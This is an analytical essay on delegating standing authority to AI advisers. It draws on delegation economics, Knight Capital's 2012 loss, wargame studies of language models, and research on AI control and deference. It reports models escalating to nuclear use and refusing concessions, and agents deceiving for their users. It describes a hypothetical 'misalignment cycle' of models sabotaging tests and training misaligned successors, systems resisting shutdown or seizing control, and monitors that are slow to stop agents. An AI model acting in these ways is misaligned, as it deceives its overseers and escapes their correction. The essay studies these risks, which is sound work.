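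Markets also have courts, and the Australian regulator could take the petrol retailers to court even if its remedy misfired. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has accused Amazon of building a tool, Project Nessie, to predict whether competitors' algorithms would follow its price rises. Amazon failed to have this claim dismissed in September 2024, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*. But MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law cannot deal with price rises that algorithms cause without collusion, and they propose regulating when and how firms set prices. Still, a slow retailer has somewhere to complain, and companies can sue each other over computing capacity. States whose AI systems compete for military advantage have no court that could make the winner give anything back.

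Winning £2 in a race on a stock exchange does not let a firm rewrite the exchange's rules, so the loser can quote again a minute later on the same terms. But an AI system that gained control of a communications network or a large share of the world's chips could change the terms on which everyone competes afterwards.

Because the prizes were small, with only about one race in a hundred worth more than £45, an average over thousands of races describes the risk well. If most windows are trivial but one in ten thousand is decisive, the average depends almost entirely on an event that may never have occurred in the data. The board could let windows pass for years, find that it lost almost nothing each time, and still know very little about how much it would lose by missing a decisive one.

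### One-off and compounding losses

A one-off loss lowers a party's position without changing its later growth, but a compounding loss slows its growth relative to its rivals, so the gap keeps widening even if the party never misses another window.

A loss tends to be one-off when a similar opportunity will come later on similar terms and the prize does not help the winner in the next contest. It is also more likely to be one-off if the loser can pass the cost on to others, as quoting firms do, and if an independent body keeps the rules fixed. The £2 races in London have all these features except that profits from racing can pay for more speed, though a slow firm can adjust its prices to allow for that. Coles's loss of market share seems to have been one-off too. Few stations opened or closed in the two years after the settlement, so its rivals can hardly have spent their extra profits on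 building new ones.

A loss tends to compound when the prize helps its winner win the next one, as computing capacity, data and better AI researchers can. Compounding also depends on whether only one party can hold the prize and how long it can keep it. A loss may also compound if it damages what the loser needs to grow, such as its customers, credit or allies. In the coercion model, the slow firm's profit stays level while the fast firm earns 0.45 more in every period. If the fast firm pays this out to its shareholders, the slow firm's prospects don't change, but if it invests the money in extending its lead, the slow firm's loss begins to compound.

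The board can reasonably estimate one-off losses. If it misses a block of capacity, it loses the extra it must pay for a replacement, plus anything it loses by waiting. The total is usually far less than the value of the block. In the earlier example, real openings came on one night in a hundred, or three to four times a year. If each miss costs an extra £20,000, letting them all pass costs about £73,000 a year, or about 0.15 per cent of a £50 million annual computing budget.

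The same sum would be nearly 15 per cent of a budget of £500,000. Losing that much every year would leave the organisation with noticeably less to invest and slow its growth. Because repeated losses can compound in this way, the board should estimate the cost of its policy over several years as well as for a single night.

The price of a replacement is also a poor guide if the rival will use the block to train the system that bids against the board next month. The board would then be in a weaker position when it buys the replacement, and weaker still when it buys the one after that.

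## Estimating what is lost by delegating

Suppose the board had given its adviser standing authority in March, and the adviser used it to claim the block of capacity at 02:18. This could harm the board in three ways. The adviser may make a mistake and repeat it thousands of times before anyone wakes up. It may carry out its plan perfectly but aim at something slightly different from what the board wants. Or this claim and the next fifty may go well, until the board can no longer manage its computing without the adviser. Of these harms, only a mistake is likely to show up promptly in the accounts.

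### Mistakes at machine speed

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American stock market regulator, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to this code when an order was complete, and did not test the code again. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on the old code.

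When the market opened, customers' orders reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which kept trading because it received no signal to stop. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there as well.

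The cost of such a fault is roughly

damage per minute × minutes until someone stops it.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute while trading. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. Its positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop tied to that limit would have triggered almost at once. An automatic stop is also a form of delegation, but it only gives a machine authority to stop acting, which is much safer than authority to act.

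Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets. The case shows how large a mistake can become at machine speed, but one famous disaster cannot show how often such mistakes happen. It is also not evidence about conflicting aims, because the old code had no aims. A second technician checking the installation could have prevented the whole loss.

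### What the right to decide is worth

Knight's staff could have disconnected the system at any time during those 45 minutes, but they did not know what was wrong and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A company's directors, for example, have formal authority over its executives but often approve whatever the executives propose because the executives know more.

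In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (here the board) and an agent (the adviser) look for a good project among several that seem alike. The board finds out for itself which project is best with probability p, and the adviser does so with probability q. The board's favourite project is worth B to the board. The adviser's favourite is worth aB to the board on average, where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their aims agree. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the board can expect

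pB + (1 − p)qaB if it keeps the right to decide, and

qaB + (1 − q)pB if it gives that right away.

The difference is pq(1 − a)B, so for given values of p and q the right to decide matters only when both sides are informed and want different things. Suppose B is £100,000, a is 0.7 and q is 0.9. A board with an even chance of discovering the best project can expect £81,500 if it keeps the right to decide and £68,000 if it delegates. If the board has no chance of finding out in time, as at 02:10, it can expect £63,000 either way.

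Urgency makes this worse. In another version of the model, a project earns money only until it becomes obsolete, so the principal gives up income while it checks. Aghion and Tirole show that the less time there is, the more cursory the check should be. With a at 0.7 and a check that takes three hours on average, a board maximizing expected income should approve any project lasting less than seven hours without checking it. This would hold even for a board free of automation bias, because it follows from a deliberate calculation.

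These results assume that a project the board dislikes is still no worse than doing nothing. If the adviser's favourite is worth £100,000 to the board seven times in ten and nothing otherwise, blind approval makes sense. If the board instead loses more than about £233,000 in each of the other three cases, blind approval loses money on average and the board should refuse every project. The right to refuse is therefore still valuable in an emergency if a bad act could do enough damage, even when the board cannot tell which acts are bad.

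Aghion and Tirole also find that giving up formal authority can help, because agents search harder when nobody can overrule them. This matters a great deal for an ambitious division manager but probably less for an AI adviser, because its owners can decide how much computing it uses on a search.

### When a biased delegate is still worth using

A delegate can know more than its principal and still want something different. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating to such an agent with asking for its advice. He finds that delegating is better as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to the principal's uncertainty.

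Suppose the right number of servers to buy tonight is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 120. Only the adviser knows the right number, and its own target is always 20 higher. The loss from a wrong purchase is the square of the error, so large errors count most.

If the board decides without help, its best choice is 60, and the squared error averages 1,200. If it delegates, the adviser always buys 20 too many, and the squared error is 400.

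Asking for advice falls between the two. The board cannot just subtract 20 from the adviser's figure, because an adviser that expected this would add another 20. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the right number is above or below 20. The board then buys 70 in the first case and 10 in the second, and the squared error averages 700. Delegating is the best choice here, even though the board knows the adviser is biased.

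With a bias of 40, the result changes. The loss from delegating is now 1,600, advice is worthless, and the board does better to guess. Delegating and guessing do equally well at a bias of about 35.

The weak point in applying this estimate to an AI adviser is that the board has to know roughly how large the adviser's bias is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the bias is 20 servers too many and a 10% chance that it is 100 too many. The average loss from delegating is then 1,360, which is more than the loss from guessing, so even a small chance that the adviser is badly misaligned can outweigh the benefit of its knowledge.

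The bias may also come from outside the organisation. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies both theories of delegation to commercial AI advisers. The vendor trains the model towards certain values, the customer writes instructions, and employees ask questions, but the customer and its employees cannot undo the vendor's training. Park tested whether models would change their recommendations in 20 business decisions when the circumstances justified a change. Llama, a Meta model with public weights, changed its recommendations much less readily after this training, and leading commercial models were at least about as rigid. When models ranked the interests of different groups, the training also changed which groups came first.

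Rigidity is sometimes an advantage, because the training that causes it also keeps a model from recommending something dangerous when a user pushes for it. But the board can't assume that an adviser shares its priorities just because the board has described them carefully.

According to Dessein, keeping a veto to limit the delegate's bias usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. A delegate that expects a possible veto has a reason to propose what the board will accept, even if something else would suit the circumstances better. If the bias is ordinary and known, the board should therefore either trust the delegate or decide for itself. A veto is more useful against the rare delegate with very different aims, provided the board has time to recognise such a delegate.

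### Language models in simulated crises

The Knight case involved no strategic judgement, and the economic models assume that the bias is known. Researchers have had language models play national leaders in a nuclear crisis to see how AI systems use authority. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself.

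On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move and chose their own without seeing the other's. Each announced an intention and took an action, and the two did not have to match. Their options ran from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and disclosed this only to the side whose action it had replaced.

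Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of games. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models, but with a deadline it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of its games. A company that tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it unusually restrained. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so they may not account for the whole difference.

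No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. This is worrying in a delegate that would have to decide which windows are not worth seizing. In some scenarios the models wrote that they had to act because the opportunity might not come again, but this was reasonable, since it was stated in the scenario. They were also playing a game that one side would win, which may have made concessions look pointless.

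A much larger study found far less use of nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios written by experts to eight models. They collected about 380,000 answers by varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were more common, and the share of answers involving either a threat or use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent.

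The two studies used different methods, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Jensen and colleagues asked models separate multiple-choice questions, while Payne's models faced a rival over many turns and could respond to its escalation. The studies also tested mostly different models, which newer ones have since replaced. Neither study put people through the same scenarios, so they don't show whether people would have done better.

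Jensen and colleagues' more useful finding for the board may be how much the answers varied. They got the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation comes from the method, which shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes answers more random. Still, a single good answer in a test is weak evidence of what the model will do next time. Consistency is not enough either, since the most consistent model on escalation also chose nuclear use most often.

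Standing authority adds to the problem because it applies repeatedly. If a delegate makes a disastrous choice in 2 per cent of decisions, authority for a single case carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster. Under standing authority, if the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster passes 50 per cent by the 35th decision.

### Why authority is hard to take back

Most of these losses seem avoidable if the adviser acts without asking and the board reverses whatever it dislikes in the morning. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, and compare it to a country that can impeach its president or shareholders who can replace a board through a takeover. It works, but if undoing a claim costs £30,000, a sensible board will undo only the mistakes that cost more than that. Anything that makes the adviser harder to overrule, such as long contracts or a lack of people who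 understand its work, raises the cost of reversal, so the board will tolerate larger mistakes.

The board may also stop wanting to intervene. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a mathematical model of a market in which every firm leaves its strategy to an AI agent. Each agent has a very large catalogue of possible business models. It predicts how they would perform, picks one, observes the result and updates its predictions. It never observes how the others would have performed.

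In time, the market settles into what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and does the best it can given its beliefs, but its beliefs about options it has never tried may be badly wrong. For example, an agent might believe that strategy A earns 10 a year and strategy B earns 8. It chooses A and earns 10, as expected. B would have earned 15, but the agent has no reason to try it, so nothing corrects the mistake.

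Managers keep the formal authority to break the pattern by adding a business model that isn't in the agent's catalogue, which starts a new round of learning. But when profits are already high, a rational manager won't do this, because the disruption might cost more than it brings in.

This is a theoretical result, and no one has yet observed an industry run in this way. Purely human organisations can fall into similar traps. The model otherwise assumes very capable AI agents, with enormous catalogues and arbitrarily long planning horizons, so the trap does not depend on the agents being weak. The main lesson for the board is that a long record of accurate predictions and good profits does not show that the adviser is choosing well, because the record covers only the windows it seized and the methods it used.

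### The value of keeping the choice open

When a choice is hard to reverse, its average result is not enough to judge it by. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for the development of natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Someone who expects to learn more about a forest's value should count losing the chance to decide later as a reason against felling it now, even if they do not mind risk. Option value is the extra value of a choice that keeps later choices open while more is being learned.

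The same reasoning applies to standing authority. Suppose the board is planning for the next two years. There is a 70 per cent chance that the adviser is reliable and would gain the board 10 a year, and a 30 per cent chance that it is unreliable and would lose 15 a year. If the board withholds authority for the first year and reviews what the adviser would have done, it will know whether the adviser is reliable.

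| Policy | Reliable adviser (70%) | Unreliable adviser (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delegate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate now, with no way back | +20 | −30 | +5 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +10 | 0 | +7 |
| Delegate now, revoke after a year if necessary | +20 | −15 | +9.5 |

Waiting gains the board 7 on average, compared with 5 from delegating permanently and nothing from never delegating, because waiting lets the board avoid the unreliable adviser altogether. If the board waited but learned nothing, it would delegate in the second year anyway and gain only 2.5 on average. The option value is therefore 7 minus 2.5, or 4.5.

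The bottom row of the table is a reason not to be too cautious. If the board can really take authority back after a year, delegating at once is the best policy, because a year of losses from an unreliable adviser does less harm than going a year without a reliable one. So the case for waiting depends on authority being hard to recover, and on a bad year not being ruinous in itself.

The value of waiting also depends on how much the board learns. If the review exposed only half of all unreliable advisers, waiting would be worth 4.75 on average, slightly less than delegating permanently at the start. This is a serious difficulty because an adviser that wanted more authority could behave well for as long as the board was watching. The table also assumes that the board loses nothing in the first year except the adviser's possible gains. If a rival used that year to move ahead permanently, at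 an average loss to the board of more than 2, waiting would again be worse than delegating.

### Where delegation has helped

Some experiments suggest that delegating can improve results even without time pressure. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on collective-risk games, in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when participants handed their decisions to an artificial agent, whether they chose a ready-made one or programmed their own. In other experiments, on bargaining, people treated others more fairly when a programmed agent acted for them.

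The likely explanation is that people who commit to a strategy beforehand can't abandon it in anger when someone else contributes too little. Even when participants could revise their agent's program between games, they kept aiming for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people who played for themselves.

This is evidence that delegating doesn't always involve a loss, but it concerns simple agents that follow a fixed strategy. An adviser that uses its own judgement at 02:18 offers much less of this benefit, because its owners don't know what they have committed themselves to. A policy of letting certain windows pass is also a commitment made in advance, so it could have some of the same advantages.

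The gains were also very unequal, which may be why most participants said afterwards they would rather play for themselves. Other experiments in the review found that delegation made people more dishonest. They preferred an agent that would cheat for them without being explicitly told to, and language models often complied. A board that would never approve a deceptive bid might still set its adviser a target that the adviser can meet only by deceiving someone.

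### Which conditions for safe deference can be checked

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about what would have to be true before people could leave even very large decisions to AI systems. These systems would do almost all the work of managing the risks from AI, including building their own successors. Delegating that work is a far bigger step than delegating a bid for computing capacity, but the conditions are useful for smaller decisions too.

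The AI systems must not scheme, meaning they must not secretly pursue their own aims while pretending to cooperate. They must accept correction and shutdown by the people in charge. They must also have good judgement and apply it faithfully to work that nobody can easily check, such as long-term strategy. They must keep meeting these conditions through the equivalent of years or decades of human work.

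AI systems need not be perfect when they are first given authority. Redwood Research hopes that good enough systems would use that authority to make themselves and their successors more trustworthy. If they have a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers, Redwood tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks above 90 per cent. This is an informed guess, and nobody knows how good the systems must be at the start. Redwood also considers deferring to AI in a hurry to be hugely risky.

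The board can check some of these conditions today, and others hardly at all:

- **Competence at work with a clear result.** The board can extend its morning reviews to the bids that the adviser would have made.
- **The ability to stop it.** The board can test spending limits, cut off the adviser's access in a drill and time how long this takes. Knight's failure was largely of this kind.
- **Acceptance of correction.** Tests can show whether the adviser obstructs a shutdown in ordinary conditions. They say less about what it would do when it had much to gain by resisting.
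- **Judgement on work that is hard to check.** Redwood Research expects tests of behaviour to give a useful signal but not a high level of assurance, because nobody has the right answers to compare with.
- **Absence of scheming.** Tests of behaviour can't settle this on their own, since a scheming system would try to pass them. Redwood Research's plan for testing assumes that someone has dealt with this problem separately.
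- **Reliability over years of work.** People cannot run a full-scale trial first, because the trial would carry the same risks as the real thing.

For routine purchases with a low spending limit and a right to return the capacity, the board would rely mainly on the adviser's competence and on its own ability to stop the adviser, and it can test both. For a rare, irreversible act that could decide the whole contest, the board would have to trust the adviser's aims and judgement, and there is no adequate test for those.

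Redwood Research says people might reasonably defer to AI before every condition is met, once deferring seems better than the alternatives. It warns that when time is short, that point could come while deferring is still extremely dangerous.

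## The argument that holding back leaves the outcome to the fastest delegators

The board has good reason to withhold authority over rare, irreversible acts. Supporters of the concession argument can accept this and still object that the rival organisation may grant such authority anyway. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Some openings close before people can decide, and a few of them matter a great deal.
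2. At least one rival will let its AI system seize them.
3. Each gain makes the next one easier, so the rival pulls ahead.
4. In the end the rival, or its AI system, settles what happens to everyone, including organisations that kept full control of their own systems.

Much of the theory behind this comes from research on AI alignment.

### Keeping a share by matching the rival

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, proved in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* that when groups compete for resources, a large majority can keep its share even if nobody knows which methods work best. Her model divides a fixed total among players under rules that treat everyone alike. If a rival coalition has a quarter of the players, the others can split into three groups of the same size, each using the rival's rule for choosing actions. All four groups are then in the same position, so each can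 expect a quarter of the total, and the majority keeps its three quarters. In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total, for any whole number k above 1.

The majority has to know what the rival's method is and be able to use it, though it does not need to know why the method works. Taylor warned that a literal copy may be useless, because the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. Smaller groups have no guarantee, and in one of Taylor's examples a bare majority takes nearly everything.

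Paul Christiano (2019) stated the general condition that such reasoning needs in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. For any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people must have an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from game theory and does not imply spying, since Christiano imagines that people's own AI systems would find good plans in the same way as the rival's. If the assumption holds, people who start with half the world's resources can expect to end with about half the influence.

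A board that lets fast windows pass deliberately breaks this assumption. The rival can use strategies that take twenty minutes, while a board that needs six hours cannot. The board's loss depends on how much influence such strategies can win, which neither Taylor nor Christiano estimates. If nearly all important gains take weeks to collect, the board can match nearly all of them.

### Obedient systems and competitive ones

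The cryptographer Wei Dai objected, in the discussion of Christiano's essay, that an AI system bound to its users' wishes may be unable to match a rival that is not. People misjudge what would serve them and cannot follow very complex plans. A corrigible system, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown, has to work within those limits, while an unaligned system can plan further ahead and exploit people's mistakes. Wei Dai saw a fundamental tension between corrigibility and long-term success.

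Christiano replied that users need not give narrow instructions. They would tell the system to make money and keep them in control of the resulting company and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company because they had heard that cars were profitable. The system could then use everything it knew about which resources were worth having to get its users into a strong position, and ask them later what they wanted to do.

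Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was equivocating. Christiano's earlier writing had described systems that followed narrow wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday, which made them seem safe, but he now gave them a much broader task to make them competitive. Christiano answered that he meant what users would want on reflection. A user who can't tell which resources are useful may still want the system to gather them.

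Under that answer, a system might resist being shut down if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its users would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano suggested that it may be wise to always enforce corrigibility, even where users would not want it on reflection.

For the board, the problem is how to word a grant of standing authority. "Claim this block below this price" is easy to check but covers few windows. "Keep us strong and in control" would cover every window, but the board could not tell from one night's bids whether the adviser had obeyed. Christiano's reply shows how an obedient system could keep up in principle, but it assumes that somebody has already built a system that understands such an instruction and reliably follows it, which nobody can yet test.

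### Whether good values can compete

Even a perfectly loyal AI system might lose if its owners' values are a handicap. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour and the parents supply the values. Carlsmith expects human labour to lose to advanced AI almost everywhere. Human values could still compete if AI systems worked to advance them.

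Making a decision involves both labour and values. Checking a report for three hours is labour, and a machine may come to do it better. Choosing which risks to run for a block of capacity expresses the board's values, and the board can do that in March, long before any window opens. The concession argument is therefore strong against a board that insists on doing all the checking by hand, but weaker against one that insists on choosing its risks.

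Carlsmith lists several ways values could put the people who hold them at a disadvantage. People who refuse to lie or steal cannot copy a strategy that depends on lying or stealing, and people who care about frail human bodies have to defend them. Agents who are less reflective or less cautious may also have an advantage, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards, and this case is the closest to the board's situation. A reader of the talk gave the example of a race to launch space probes, in which anyone who wanted to think first would start late.

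His hardest case is a "locust-like" system that values growth for its own sake and might burn the resources of a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A competitor that wanted the galaxy for any other purpose would not do this, and would fall behind. Rivals that dislike an arms race can agree to end it, but a system that likes the race gains nothing from such an agreement.

Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition. This frightens him because it calls for strong central control. His talk is openly speculative and concerns the very distant future, so it gives little reason to expect locust-like bidders for computing capacity. It is much easier to imagine that less cautious bidders would have an advantage.

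### The arithmetic of unequal growth

Suppose two organisations start with equal resources. One multiplies its resources by a every year and its rival multiplies by b. After t years, the first organisation's share of their combined resources is

share = 1 / (1 + (b/a)ᵗ).

The table shows this share in three cases. In the last, the rival gains 10 per cent at the start, and the two then grow equally fast.

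| Years | Doubles, rival triples | Doubles, rival grows 2.1-fold | Rival gains 10% once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 49% | 48% |
| 2 | 31% | 48% | 48% |
| 5 | 12% | 44% | 48% |
| 10 | 2% | 38% | 48% |

An organisation can grow fast and still lose share to a faster rival. One that doubles every year is 32 times its original size after five years, but its share is under 12 per cent because the rival has grown to 243 times its own. The single gain permanently lowers its share by about two percentage points.

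How quickly the organisation loses share depends on the size of the gap. Against a rival that triples every year, its share falls to a tenth in about five and a half years. Against one that grows 2.1-fold, this takes about 45 years. Restraint can also be temporary. If the slower organisation learned after two years how to delegate safely, and then tripled every year as well, its share would stay at 31 per cent. That is a large loss, but the organisation would still have some influence over what happens.

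### Critch's automated firms

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described where such competition might lead in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Firms without heavy automation fall behind, so the others adopt it. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another in a "production web". They stop using banks run by people because those banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail.

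Board members are worried and overwhelmed, and can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives threaten them, the firms' facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs to shut down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

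Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives the process no matter who takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the group carries on and that person rejoins it. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member.

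A lone board that lets its windows pass resembles the person who wanders off, which supports the concession argument. But the boards that kept up with the group also lost control, so while the story is a reason to think a board that holds back alone will fail, it is no reason to think delegating will succeed.

Critch's scenario is also a story rather than a forecast, and one step is open to doubt. A firm whose AI system served its shareholders could automate fully, trade just as fast and still leave them enough oxygen to breathe. Critch's firms don't leave enough because their true objectives are opaque by-products of training for productive business practices. The disaster therefore requires AI systems that don't reliably serve the people who delegate to them, as well as competition.

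### The argument in government and business

The American policy of treating slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" comes from an AI strategy memorandum that the Secretary of War sent to senior Pentagon leaders and combatant commanders on 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", it describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future. The Department of War is to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and officials must weigh risk trade-offs as if the country were at war. One of the first seven projects covers AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to executing the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

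The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk, so its ranking of the two is a policy rather than a finding. Most of it concerns how quickly the department adopts AI. An army could install a new model every month and still require an officer to approve each attack. But rapid adoption leaves less time to discover a model's faults, and the Secretary wants obstacles removed in areas that include testing and certification. Officers would then know less about a system when they were under the most pressure to trust it.

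AI companies are delegating much of their own research. In November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected what the companies had disclosed:

- **Code.** AI agents write more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase.
- **Leadership of work.** Agents led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.
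- **Human review.** People review less than 0.01 per cent of agents' activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

In September, agents at OpenAI did three days of work for every day a human researcher worked, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. By November, they did 5.7 days.

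"Leading" a task here means doing most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues infer that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions too, but they also describe decision-making as the part that has shifted least to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The review figure would be less alarming if nearly all the activity were harmless, although people would still depend on the monitors to find any that wasn't.

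Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies further. They quote the industry's expectation that an early advantage could compound into "a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors.

### Why the last human steps cost the most speed

Sessions with Anthropic's model Claude spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, by the company's own account. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why such waiting matters more as everything else speeds up. If people keep a fraction h of the work, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

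1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

An AI system that works 100 times faster than people could do a project that takes them 100 days in one day. If people keep 10 days of the work, the system does the other 90 in 0.9 days, so the project takes 10.9 days, about 9 times faster than with people alone. If they keep only one day, it takes 1.99 days, about 50 times faster. Giving up that last day of human work therefore doubles the speed of a process that is already 50 times faster.

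Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an early example. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this increase overstates the real productivity gain. Human review of that code became a new bottleneck. A company in this position can speed up a great deal by dropping the review.

Defenders of restraint reply that human work slows a process only if the machine has to wait for it. If reviewers check Monday's work while the system does Tuesday's, the review adds almost nothing to the total time. Only irreversible steps have to wait for review.

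The other reply is that other things besides people also slow a project down. Suppose 10 of the 100 days are experiments that depend on computing power and that AI cannot shorten. The project then speeds up 8.4-fold with one day of human decisions and 9.2-fold without it, so the human day reduces the speed by less than a tenth instead of by half. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that, in real AI research, making the labour about five times faster would only double the pace of progress. Anthropic thought doubling the pace would take far more than that, roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed.

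Amdahl's law describes average pace, so it does not show how many windows an organisation misses by keeping a human step. Six hours of deliberation fit easily into a two-day project, but an organisation that takes that long will miss a twenty-minute window.

### Whether missed windows compound

The arithmetic of unequal growth applies to missed windows only if the prizes get larger as the winner grows. Suppose the board's organisation and its rival start at the same size and both double every year, and the rival also wins one prize a year that the board lets pass. If each prize is worth 10 per cent of the rival's current size, the board's share of their combined size falls to 28 per cent after ten years and 13 per cent after twenty. If each prize is worth 10 per cent of the rival's original size, it soon becomes small compared with what both sides already have, and the board's share never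 falls below 45 per cent.

A block of computing capacity looks more like the fixed prize, and a faster research method more like the growing one. The best evidence that leads can compound comes from AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

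The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

If the finding is right, delegating research speeds up a company's progress. The finding is much weaker evidence that passing up fast windows slows progress, because programming and experiments go on for months and people can stop or repeat most of them. The board could delegate this work, keep most of the gain in speed, and still refuse to let its adviser act alone at 02:00.

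Supporters can answer that the two are hard to separate for long. A company far ahead in research will eventually find openings that only its own systems are quick enough to use. It may also be able to coerce slower rivals, as the fast firm did in Brown and MacKay's pricing model. This reply is plausible for rivals at the frontier of AI research, but less so for two organisations that only buy capacity in the same market.

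### Whether the delegator or its delegate wins

An organisation that wins through its AI system benefits only if it still controls that system. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their affairs to 100 billion AI employees. If this went badly, the employees might go beyond embezzling a little money and seize the means by which people could delegate to someone else. They would also be strong enough to stop people from undoing the delegation.

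Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" through which this could begin inside an AI company. A model with the wrong aims helps train its successor, passes those aims on, and sabotages the tests that would expose them. Each generation is more capable than the last, so the misalignment becomes more dangerous and harder to find.

Human approval may not break the cycle. In one trial, researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people the agents advised chose it 86 per cent of the time. Stopping a system can also be slow. When an agent at OpenAI misbehaved, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

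These cases don't show that fast delegators usually lose control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low. It also says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Defenders of restraint conclude that a head start may be worth little to the rival that has it. Some fast delegators will damage themselves, as Knight Capital did in 45 minutes. Supporters of the concession argument reply that the board has still lost if the rival's AI system escapes its owners' control and keeps what it gained. They are right, but the board's own system could also escape, which reduces what the board can gain by delegating.

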